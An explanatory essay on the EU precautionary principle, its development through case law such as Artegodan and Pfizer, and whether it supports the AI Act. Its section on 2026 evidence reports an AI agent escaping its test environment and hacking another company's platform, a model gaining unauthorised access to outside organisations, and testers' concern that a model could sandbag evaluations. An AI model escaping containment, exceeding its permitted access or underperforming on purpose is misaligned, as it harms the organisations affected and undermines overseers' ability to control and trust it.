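# The EU precautionary principle (Article 191 TFEU) and the regulation of artificial intelligence

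## What the treaty says and how the courts widened it

The precautionary principle is a rule of European Union law that allows public authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established whether the risk is real or how large it is. The principle appears once in the EU treaties, in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which concerns environmental policy. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the EU courts have also applied it to food, medicines and consumer products. Supporters of strict rules on artificial intelligence now appeal to it, while critics of those rules cite the conditions attached to it or reject the principle. Both sides first have to show that it applies beyond the environment, which depends on one sentence of treaty text and a handful of judgments.

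EU law distinguishes precaution from prevention, the principle that authorities should stop harm from a known risk before it occurs. For example, renderers had long turned slaughterhouse waste into animal feed, a practice known to risk spreading pathogens. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution took a preventive approach in 1979 when it recommended minimum processing standards for the industry, as the European Environment Agency recounts. The European Commission's ban on British beef exports in March 1996 over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") was precautionary, because scientists did not know exactly how the disease spread and could not exclude infection through muscle meat.

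### The wording of Article 191

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, got its first treaty article on the environment, Article 130r, from the Single European Act of 1986. The Maastricht Treaty added precaution to it in 1992 (Ferri 2025, *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*). That same year, the Rio Earth Summit adopted its own version, under which states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Article 130r later became Article 174 of the EC Treaty (Sands and Galizzi, *Documents in European Community Environmental Law*), and it has been Article 191 TFEU since 2009. The Maastricht wording on precaution, reproduced in SEHN's *Government Positions*, a collection of official statements on the principle, matches today's almost word for word.

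Under the current text (European Union, 2012), environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on three others: preventive action, repair of damage at its source, and payment by the polluter. The article lists precaution and prevention separately but defines neither. Its third paragraph also requires the EU to take several factors into account when it prepares environmental policy, including the available scientific data and "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action".

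The principle binds the EU institutions when they make environmental policy. Article 191 leaves open how serious a harm must be, how much evidence an authority needs and how long a precautionary measure may last.

Article 191 also does not give the EU power to pass laws. The EU may legislate only where a treaty article, called the legal basis, empowers it to. For the environment, the legal basis is Article 192. The Court of Justice, the higher of the two EU courts, explained this limit in *Fipa*, a dispute over the clean-up of polluted land in Italy. The Court said, in a passage quoted in GAVC Law's *FIPA, Tws Automation and Ivan*, that the environmental principles "do no more than define the general environmental objectives of the European Union", because Article 192 leaves it to the Parliament and the Council to decide what to do about them. A principle guides how an institution uses a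 power it already has. A law on AI therefore needs a separate legal basis, and the EU's AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise rules for the internal market.

### The beef ban

The courts began to apply precaution outside environmental policy in the BSE case. On 20 March 1996, according to a later account in The Independent, a British scientific committee reported that exposure to BSE was "the most likely explanation" for a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, an incurable human brain disease. The Commission responded by banning all exports of cattle, beef and derived products from the United Kingdom to other member states and the rest of the world. The British government asked the Court of Justice to annul the ban (Case C-180/96). It argued that narrower measures would have been enough, such as a Community-wide ban on the tissues most likely to carry the infection.

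The Court upheld the ban in 1998. In the key sentence, paragraph 99 (text on BAILII, a free online law library), it held that where it is uncertain whether a risk to human health exists or how large it is, the institutions may act to protect people before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". In support, the judges cited Article 130r's aim of protecting human health, its high level of protection and its principle of preventive action. They did not cite the precautionary principle, although the article had contained it for several years.

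The ban was easier to defend because it was a temporary emergency measure, which the Commission had undertaken to review after further scientific study. The standard of review also helped the Commission, since in farm policy the judges asked only whether the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". The Court linked farm policy to environmental policy by recalling that, under the treaty of the time, health protection formed part of all the Community's other policies.

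### The slimming drugs

Four years later, in a case about slimming drugs, an EU court made this formula a general principle of EU law. Such principles are unwritten or partly written rules that the EU courts use to interpret and review EU measures in any field they cover.

The drugs were amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, which act on the central nervous system to make people feel full sooner. Doctors in several member states had prescribed them for years. In May 1995 Germany referred them to the EU's scientific committee on medicines, suspecting that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. An international study proved the link, and the committee found that the risk was higher after three months of treatment. Patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average and regained the weight when they stopped. The committee still thought the benefits outweighed the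 risks, provided that the product information changed. The Commission ordered the changes in December 1996, which was prevention rather than precaution because the lung risk had already been proven.

Belgium and Austria reopened the matter. In August 1999 the committee concluded that the drugs lacked efficacy, because a treatment for obesity now had to show long-term results. On 9 March 2000 the Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the drugs' marketing authorisations within 30 days. The German company Artegodan and 15 other firms sued.

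They won on 26 November 2002, in *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities*. The Court of First Instance, the lower EU court (called the General Court since 2009), held that the Commission had no power to issue the orders. National authorities had granted the authorisations under national procedures, and the directive the Commission relied on covered only authorisations granted under an EU procedure. The orders therefore had no legal basis, however good the health reasons for them. That was enough to decide the case, but the judges also considered what would have followed if the Commission had had the power. The general principle appears in this second part of the judgment.

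The court started from the treaty's express text. Article 174(2) EC made the principle binding in environmental policy, and Article 174(1) included the protection of human health among that policy's aims (paragraph 182). Although the treaty mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, the court considered it "broader in scope" (paragraph 183). Its purpose was to ensure a high level of protection for health, consumer safety and the environment "in all the Community's spheres of activity". The court relied on provisions from across the treaty. Article 3(p) listed a contribution to a high level of health protection among the Community's activities, Article 153 referred to a high level of consumer protection, and Article 174(2) set the same level for the environment. Articles 6 and 152(1) required the Community to build environmental and health protection into all its policies.

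The Court of First Instance therefore concluded in paragraph 184 that precaution is a general principle of Community law. It requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment", and to put those interests before economic ones. In paragraph 185 the court cited the beef judgment as settled case law on the precautionary principle, although the Court of Justice had not used that name in the cited passage. Paragraph 186 leaves much of the decision to the authority, because whether to invoke the principle depends on the level of protection the authority has chosen. That choice must respect proportionality (a measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary) and non-discrimination.

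The weak step in the reasoning is from paragraph 183 to paragraph 184. A high level of protection settles how much safety to aim for, but a legislature could aim high and still insist on proof before it acts. The inference holds only if waiting for proof would itself lower the level of protection. That is plausible for BSE, with its long incubation period, but the court did not spell it out. Paragraph 184 also strengthens the principle, because it *requires* the institutions to act where the beef judgment said only that they *may*. The permission protects a cautious authority from legal challenge. A litigant could use the duty to challenge an authority that did nothing, though the discretion in paragraph 186 would make such a claim hard to win.

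### The evidence rule

Before a medicine can be sold, the company must prove that it works and is safe. While the authorisation is in force (five years at the time), the burden of proof lies with the authority that wants to withdraw it. The companies argued that the authority had to prove beyond doubt that a medicine was harmful or ineffective, and that the Commission had shifted the burden onto them by acting on mere doubts.

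In paragraphs 191 to 194, the court held that an authority acting as a precaution must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that gives reasonable grounds for doubting the drug's safety or efficacy, but need not resolve the scientific uncertainty. If new data raise serious doubts that tip the balance of benefit and risk against the drug, the authority must suspend or withdraw it. The court denied that this reverses the burden of proof. It is right that the authority still has to bring the evidence, but the authority has to show only reasonable doubt, not actual harm. The court also required the evidence to be new, because without new evidence a company that had already proved its product could rely on that proof until the authorisation ran out, and because patients had an interest in keeping a range of treatments.

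The Commission failed this test too. It conceded that its medical data in 1999 were the same as in 1996. Medical opinion about what counts as an effective treatment had changed, but not because of new findings. The scientific committee had said that it could not rule out damage to heart valves. The judges gave this no weight because the committee had found no solid evidence that the drugs increased that risk, and a danger does not raise reasonable doubt merely because nobody can exclude it.

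### How much authority the judgment has

The Commission appealed on both points. In *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003) the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal because the Commission had lacked the power to issue the orders. The Court found it unnecessary "to rule on the other pleas and arguments", so it neither approved nor rejected the reasoning on precaution.

When Artegodan sued for damages, the General Court treated everything in its 2002 judgment as final because the appeal against it had been dismissed. The Court of Justice corrected this in *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2012). It held that it had never ruled on the conditions for withdrawing a medicine, so the General Court's findings on them were not final. It then decided the question itself and reached the opposite conclusion. A new consensus among doctors about how to judge a treatment, together with doubts in the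 profession about the drug, can justify withdrawal just as new data can. The Commission therefore had adequate grounds for withdrawal in 2000, but it still lacked the power to order it.

That ruling displaces the demand for new data in paragraph 194 but does not affect paragraphs 182 to 186. The Court of Justice repeated that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, but its own findings do not mention the precautionary principle. The best-known statement that precaution is a general principle is therefore still the lower court's, and it appears in a part of the judgment that was not necessary for the result.

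The principle's wider reach has firmer support in case law. The Court of Justice had already applied the idea to farm policy in the beef case, and the Court of First Instance did so again in 2002 for antibiotics in animal feed, in *Pfizer* and a companion case that the case note *Precautionary Principle* discusses. A 2016 judgment on electronic cigarettes, *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd. v. Secretary of State for Health*, in the Tobacco Control Laws database, is more important for AI. Because the evidence did not show whether vaping leads people on to tobacco or makes smoking look normal again, the Court of Justice held that the EU legislature "had to take account of the precautionary principle". The case note *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* records that the disputed rules rested on Article 114, the internal-market power that also supports most of the AI Act.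 The highest EU court has therefore accepted precaution in a law made under that power, although the risk in that case was still to human health.

Governments could have written the wider principle into the treaties, but the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 left it in the environment article. The Commission's Communication of 2000 had already treated it as reaching well beyond the environment. In December 2000 the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, declared the principle "also applicable to human health" and to animal and plant health, in a text printed in Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7860*. It added that it might be useful to examine whether to consolidate the principle formally. Scholars mostly accept the result the courts reached. Ferri calls precaution a general principle of EU law, but finds its nature, definition and scope still uncertain.

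### The same clauses today

The clauses that the court brought together in 2002 survive under new numbers, except for Article 3(p), which survives only partly. Marín Durán and Morgera's *Commentary on Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* reproduces the official explanation that matches Articles 6 and 174 EC with Articles 11 and 191 TFEU. Article 3(p) has no exact successor. The closest provision in the treaty text hosted by WTI is Article 6(a), which lets the EU support and supplement member states' action on human health.

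| Clause cited in 2002 | Subject | Nearest clause now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(p) EC | Health protection as a Community activity | Article 6(a) TFEU |
| Article 6 EC | Environmental protection in all policies | Article 11 TFEU |
| Article 152(1) EC | Health protection in all policies | Article 168(1) TFEU |
| Article 153 EC | Consumer protection | Article 169 TFEU |
| Article 174(2) EC | Environmental policy, including precaution | Article 191(2) TFEU |

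The court could have added Article 95(3) EC, now Article 114(3) TFEU. It requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes internal-market laws on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, and to take account of new scientific facts. This clause is the most relevant to AI because it governs proposals under Article 114.

Fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment appear neither in the court's list nor in Article 114(3). The 2002 wording clearly covers the risk that an AI component in a medical device injures patients, but not the risk that a recruitment system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The AI Act is meant to guard against both risks.

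## When precaution is allowed and what limits it

The precautionary principle applies to most EU policies, and without conditions an authority could cite scientific doubt to ban almost anything. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, a policy paper of 2 February 2000, sets out the main official list of conditions. The Council had asked for clear guidelines in 1999, and the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

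The Communication is guidance, and the Commission wrote that it did not change the treaty or EU legislation. The courts have since given it more weight. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a ruling on antibiotics, the Court of First Instance treated the Communication as a codification of the law as it already stood in December 1998.

### From a possible harm to a political decision

The procedure starts when someone identifies a harmful effect that a product, process or phenomenon might have. Scientists then evaluate the evidence as completely as they can. The Commission divides this work, called risk assessment, into four tasks: identifying the agent that may do harm, describing how severe its effects are and at what dose they occur, estimating how much people or the environment are exposed to it, and combining the results into an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is.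 Where possible, scientists should also report how reliable the estimate is and what research is missing.

The principle applies only if scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. If scientists can determine the risk, ordinary prevention applies. A lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction. The authority must consider the views of scientists who see a danger, even if they are a minority, provided those scientists are reputable.

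The last step, risk management, is political. Public authorities, not scientists, decide whether society should accept the uncertain risk and what to do if it should not. The Commission places the precautionary principle in this step. It separates risk management from risk assessment because scientists already build caution into their own work, for example by applying a safety factor when they set the acceptable daily intake of a chemical. The principle is for cases where the data are insufficient even for that. The separation is not perfect, because an annex lets assessors assume the worst case when data are inadequate. The Commission concedes there that combining many such assumptions exaggerates the risk, so a minister who adds precaution to the resulting estimate counts the same uncertainty twice.

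An authority that invokes the principle may decide to do nothing, fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or pass a binding law. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate, though in the Commission's view it can be the only possible response.

### The conditions on a measure

Most of the conditions apply to any measure an authority takes against a risk, whether the risk is scientifically uncertain or well understood.

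The Commission judges proportionality against the level of protection the authority has chosen. The authority should consider milder options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or a safer substitute. It must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. But it should count harm that will surface only ten or twenty years later, because such a risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure.

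Non-discrimination requires the authority to treat comparable situations alike, so it may not arbitrarily single out a product because of where it comes from. Consistency means that the measure should be similar in nature and scope to those already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Ignorance about a risk is therefore not in itself a reason to regulate it far more harshly than a similar risk that scientists have measured.

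The authority must also compare the short- and long-term costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. This should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. The comparison also covers how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it, and here too public health comes first.

A precautionary measure is provisional, though it need not have an end date. It may stay in force as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk seems too high. Research must continue in the meantime so that the authority can review the measure. This is the weakest of the conditions, because if nobody does the research, a provisional measure can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

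Who must produce the scientific evidence depends on whether a product needs approval before sale. Pesticides, food additives and medicines do, and the law treats them as dangerous until companies have done the necessary scientific work. Where no approval is required, users, consumer associations or public authorities may have to show the danger. The Commission allows an authority to shift that burden to the producer for a particular measure, but rejects a general rule that does so.

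### The antibiotic in animal feed

The Court of First Instance applied these ideas in detail in *Pfizer* (Case T-13/99), decided on 11 September 2002. The case concerned virginiamycin, a streptogramin antibiotic. Farmers had for years mixed low doses of such drugs into feed because they made animals grow faster on less food. *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the court's press release as printed in Times Higher Education, reports that many scientists had warned since the 1970s that the practice could breed resistant bacteria. Resistance to virginiamycin could extend to related drugs that doctors use and could pass from animals to people, notably through food, making some dangerous infections harder to treat. Nobody had proved that feeding the drug to animals caused resistance in people.

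Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the Danish Veterinary Laboratory saw no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which answered on 10 July 1998 that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The committee shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals, but thought a full risk assessment had to wait for figures on how much resistance passes to people.

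The committee also found the Danish data weak. The laboratory had shown resistance moving between bacteria in vitro, but only with a single strain chosen because it exchanged genes readily, which the committee called artificial. One resistance gene, satA, had been found in bacteria from both animals and patients, but only in a minority of the animal strains. Existing drugs also still worked in Denmark, where fewer than 1% of *Staphylococcus aureus* strains resisted methicillin, compared with 30% in France. A few days after this opinion, Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

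On 17 December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives, while four more stayed on the market. The Council drew on the committee's analysis but rejected its conclusion. The committee had acknowledged a potential risk, and bodies including the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. The Council did not want to risk the effectiveness of human medicines while it waited for figures. It described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

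Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban and to suspend it in the meantime. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused the suspension because economic interests could not outweigh public health. Three years later the court also refused to annul the ban.

The judges held that the committee only advises. Its members are not accountable to voters, and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". But the judges rejected the Council's remark at the hearing that nothing in the committee's opinion could influence its position. An institution that departs from expert advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the advice. It may build on the parts of the advice it accepts, as the Council had done.

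The judges rejected Pfizer's other arguments, which relied on conditions in Denmark and on the situation at the time. The institutions had to assess the risk for the whole Community, and resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread. The judges also accepted that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that patients with weak immune systems deserve protection even if few others would fall ill. Given the stakes for human health, they did not consider the ban disproportionate.

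### Uncertain risks and hypothetical ones

Pfizer had argued that the institutions must show a risk to be probable. It accused them of demanding zero risk instead, a test no product can pass because nobody can prove that a substance will never do harm. The judges agreed with the company on zero risk. A measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical" view of the risk, or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". But they followed the beef judgment in not demanding full proof of the risk. The institutions had to show that they had made as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective basis, that the drug posed a risk.

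The court defines a hazard as anything that could cause harm, whereas a risk involves some probability that it will. Virginiamycin was a hazard as soon as someone could describe how resistance might spread. Resistant bacteria in animals, the shared gene and the transfer experiments gave grounds to think that this might happen. Without that evidence, the Council would have had only a conjecture, like the heart-valve damage in *Artegodan*.

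The judges set no minimum probability. The authority chooses its own threshold, and may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be and how concrete the danger looks on current knowledge. It can therefore act on a lower probability when the harm would be grave and permanent. Severity does not replace evidence, however: a catastrophe that nobody has supported with data is still hypothetical in the court's sense. (The judgment counts the choice of threshold as part of risk assessment, while the Commission's Communication treats it as risk management. Both leave it to the politicians.)

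### How closely the judges look

EU courts review precautionary decisions lightly. When an institution has to make complex scientific assessments, the judges check whether it made a manifest (obvious) error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, but do not replace its assessment with their own. They also defer to some extent to the institution's findings of fact. To compensate, they review procedure more strictly. The institution must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and must take scientific advice that meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency.

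Critics object that judges who look only for obvious mistakes will accept weak evidence as long as the institution presents it in an orderly way. *Pfizer* gives this objection some support. The court said that the institutions may bypass the scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances, then found such circumstances in the same case. The committee had dismissed the rat study without giving reasons, yet the judges let the institutions evaluate it themselves because the institutions already knew enough about the subject. In the companion case, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the judges upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, because they found research on related antibiotics sufficient, although the committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc before the ban.

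Segnana defends the approach. Scientists cannot decide whether an uncertain risk is acceptable for society, and the procedural duties ensure that every decision rests on data that a court can check. Closer review also seems unlikely to achieve much where specialists disagree, since judges are worse placed than either side to settle the science.

The duties do have some force. Two months after *Pfizer*, the same court found in *Artegodan* that the Commission had no new evidence against the slimming drugs. In May 2018, in *BASF Agro and Others v Commission* (T-584/13), the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not examined their costs and benefits beforehand. The judges relied on the Communication for that requirement, even though it is only guidance. In both cases the judges caught a missing step, which is much easier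 than catching a bad study, so a company has a good chance of winning if the authority skipped the analysis but a poor one if the authority did the analysis on thin data.

### Testing a law against the principle

Whereas Pfizer complained of too much precaution, the complaint in *Blaise* (Case C-616/17) was of too little, and it concerned a law instead of a decision on one product. On 27 September 2016, Mathieu Blaise and 20 other activists entered shops in Ariège, in southern France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) records their defence that they had acted out of necessity and in line with the precautionary principle, to warn customers and protect public health. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether Regulation 1107/2009, the EU's law on pesticide approval,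 was compatible with the principle.

The regulation is already precautionary, since a company must show that its product has no harmful effect on health before anyone may sell it. The French court doubted that this was enough. Among other things, it was concerned that the applicant decides what to name as the active substance, that several substances may be harmful in combination, that the public cannot see the whole file, and that the finished product may not be tested for long-term toxicity.

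The Court of Justice reviewed the regulation against the precautionary principle. It held that the legislature must create rules that give the authorities enough information to assess a product's risks before they approve it. Agence Europe's *Court confirms validity of regulation on placing on market of plant protection* reports that the judges again applied the manifest error standard and found no such error. According to Rouby (2024), in *Outstanding rulings on pesticides*, the regulation defines "active substance", and its data requirements prevent applicants from freely choosing which substance to designate as active.

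Other provisions quoted in the judgment address the remaining concerns. A product must not have any immediate or delayed harmful effect on human health, including any known effect in combination with other substances. The applicant must submit peer-reviewed studies from the last ten years along with its own tests. The state that examines the application must assess it independently and can demand more data, and the Commission may review an approval at any time.

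*Blaise* confirms that precaution binds the legislature as well as the Commission, and that people who want more protection can invoke it. Courts review their claims as lightly as those of a company that wants less. The ruling covers only the rules as written, so anyone who thinks that regulators apply them carelessly has to challenge the approval of a particular product.

### Withdrawing an approval

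The Commission used its power to reopen approvals for neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides suspected of harming bees. In 2013 it severely restricted three of them: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. Bayer and Syngenta sued that August (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*). The General Court ruled against them in 2018, on the same day that BASF won its case over fipronil. Only Bayer appealed, and it lost again in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2021), known as *Bayer CropScience* (C-499/18 P).

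Buglife, one of the environmental groups that had intervened on the Commission's side, said that the Commission may act on any new scientific evidence and choose from a wide range of measures. Its statement appears in Countryside Jobs Service's *EU Court of Justice rejects Bayer attempt to overturn bee-killing pesticide ban* (2021). Buglife was on the winning side, but its interpretation fits the text of the regulation, under which the Commission needs only "indications", in the light of new knowledge, that a substance no longer meets the criteria. An approval therefore gives a pesticide maker only limited security, as *Artegodan* had already shown for medicines.

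### The test as a checklist

An authority that wants to rely on the precautionary principle should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

1. Has it identified a specific harm that the product or activity might cause?
2. Have independent experts assessed the evidence as thoroughly as the time and data allow?
3. Does the evidence point to a real risk, even though its likelihood or size remains uncertain?
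4. Have politically responsible decision-makers judged that risk unacceptable, and given scientific reasons for any departure from expert advice?
5. Does the measure achieve the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk or restricting more than necessary?
6. Does it treat comparable cases alike and match existing measures against similar risks?
7. Has the authority compared the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting?
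8. Is it clear who must produce the missing evidence, and will the authority review the measure when that evidence arrives?

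## Whether the principle supports the AI Act

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, describes its main parts:

- Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.
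- High-risk systems, which include some medical devices and tools for screening job applicants, must meet safety and rights requirements before they go on the market. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties.
- Article 50 requires transparency. Under rules in force since August 2026, certain systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and generated content must carry a watermark or similar signal.
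- Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have transparency and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through the many products built on a model.

Most of the Act rests on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market power. The reason, given in Recital 3 of the Act's preamble, is that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and diverging rules could fragment the market. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, is the basis for a few rules on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and risk assessments of individuals.

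Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, asks whether a power to harmonise the internal market can support a law that reaches so far into privacy and equal treatment. The Court of Justice has allowed the legislature to use Article 114 to prevent likely future trade barriers, but not where market harmonisation is merely incidental to another goal. There is a good case that the Act meets this test, because it replaces potential national rules with common ones. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* calls it "product safety legislation at heart". That description also strengthens the case for applying the precautionary principle, because the courts developed the principle largely in cases about products.

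Recitals 1 to 8, on the Act's aims and legal bases, set a "high level of protection" as an aim but do not name the precautionary principle. Recital 8 does cite a European Parliament resolution of October 2020, which explicitly called for precaution towards AI, according to Amodio in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*.

### Permission, guidance and duty

People who appeal to precaution in support of AI rules may be making any of three claims. The principle may *permit* the EU to regulate AI before anyone has proved the harm. It may *guide* how officials and judges read the rules the EU has adopted. Or it may *oblige* the EU to adopt such rules, so that a court could find fault with a law that was too weak. The permission is the easiest to defend, and it needs four premises:

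1. The principle applies outside environmental policy.
2. It covers the kinds of harm that AI may cause.
3. There are reasonable grounds for concern, although the size of the risk is uncertain.
4. The measures meet the principle's conditions.

Case law has largely settled that the precautionary principle applies beyond environmental policy. The court in *Artegodan* declared it a general principle, and the Court of Justice later accepted the use of precaution in e-cigarette rules adopted under Article 114. The other premises need to be tested against particular uses of AI.

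### Which harms count

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to find tumours on scans. If the software misses one, the patient may die, so the harm clearly concerns public health. The manufacturer can measure much of the risk by running the software on scans with known diagnoses, and acting on a known error rate is prevention. Precaution becomes relevant when there is too little data to assess the risk, for instance when nobody knows how the software performs on patients unlike those in its training data.

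A hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin is much harder to bring under the precautionary principle, which the courts have tied to health, safety, consumer protection and the environment. The applicant suffers discrimination, which is neither an illness nor an injury, and is not acting as a consumer. Even so, the EU legislature clearly meant the AI Act to address such harm, since recital 5 covers "material or immaterial" harm, including societal and economic harm. Recital 48 lists rights that AI can affect, such as the right to a fair trial.

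One way to close this gap is to rely on recital 1, which calls for a high level of protection for fundamental rights as well as for health and safety. The *Artegodan* court inferred the principle from treaty clauses on a high level of protection, so a future court might draw the same inference for rights. However, that court relied on treaty clauses, and a recital in an ordinary law cannot by itself widen a general principle of EU law.

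Gulotta makes the more practical argument that judges can apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights directly, but only after someone has been harmed, which she considers too late to be effective. She also points out that the principle has already spread from the environment to health. The delay in court protection is a good reason to check hiring tools before employers use them, but the legislature does not need the precautionary principle to require that, because discrimination in hiring is a familiar harm that providers can test for. The Charter and ordinary prevention are a safer basis for such rules.

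A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, can cause harms to health and harms of other kinds. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Gulotta quotes, covers both, listing health, safety, security, rights and society at large. Helping someone make a dangerous pathogen would harm health, while breaking into a company's servers would harm property and security, unless the servers ran something like a hospital or a power grid. There is real scientific uncertainty about frontier models, unlike the hiring tool.

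### The evidence in 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence that the danger from frontier models is more than hypothetical. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises two of them, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked the platform of another AI company, Hugging Face. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

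In *Pfizer*, laboratory and animal evidence was enough for the Council to act. The AI evidence is stronger in one respect, because the agents reached real organisations. This shows that an agent can get past its developer's limits and enter other people's systems. The precautionary principle was made for situations like this, where there is evidence of a risk but it is still uncertain how often the harm will happen and how much damage a more capable agent could do.

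The incidents do not show that AI could end humanity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Under the Commission's Communication, an authority must take the views of reputable scientists into account. But the survey would not be enough on its own under *Pfizer*, because it records what experts believe without evaluating the data behind those beliefs. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to the scientific assessment that the court required. Gulotta cites it for the uncertainty about AI's development.

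It is also hard to tell from tests how dangerous a model is. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites the evaluation organisation METR, which warned that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. A good result may therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low. This uncertainty supports precaution, but it cannot replace positive evidence of danger, since otherwise an authority could treat every reassuring test as suspicious.

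### Whether the measures meet the conditions

The structure of the Act fits the principle's conditions fairly well. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes how the controls become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe, as proportionality requires. Recital 7 calls for rules that are non-discriminatory and consistent with the EU's trade commitments. The Commission, advised by independent experts, can also update the list of high-risk uses as the technology changes. Gulotta sees precaution in this arrangement because it lets the EU act on scientific advice before a new use of AI has violated anyone's rights.

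Each rule in the AI Act needs its own evidence, even if the Act is well structured. This includes the computing threshold for the most capable models and the ban on emotion recognition at work. The argument therefore supports allowing the EU to regulate uncertain AI risks to health and safety, most strongly for frontier models.

### Precaution in the reading of the bans

The European Commission's 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets Article 5. The ban on manipulation applies only if "significant harm", which the Act does not define, results or is reasonably likely. Paragraph 93 derives a "comprehensive approach" to harm from the Act's high level of protection and Article 191(2) TFEU. Under this approach, authorities should consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate injuries.

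Gulotta calls this the Commission's first reference to the precautionary principle in relation to AI. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* likewise reports that the guidelines stress precaution. But paragraph 93 does not use the word, and Article 191(2) also contains the high level of protection and three other principles, including preventive action, which the preceding paragraph mentions. The guidelines do cite *Waddenvereniging*, a 2004 judgment in which the Court of Justice relied on the precautionary principle to protect a nature site from cockle fishing. Gulotta's reading is plausible, but the Commission never explicitly says that precaution applies.

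The practical effect is also limited. The Commission widens the kinds of harm that count, but still requires a plausible causal link between the AI practice and the harm. It also excludes minor injuries such as bruises. Gulotta criticises this exclusion because she thinks any physical or psychological harm should count as significant. A Commission official also told reporters that the guidelines "are not legally binding", according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, so a court could read the ban differently.

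### Precaution in the code for frontier models

The 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) refers to the principle by name in its Safety and Security chapter. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, though signing does not prove compliance. In recital (g) of the chapter, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment".

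Under the recital, companies identifying systemic risks should therefore extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research, not just consider what models can do today. The commitments put this into practice by requiring each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

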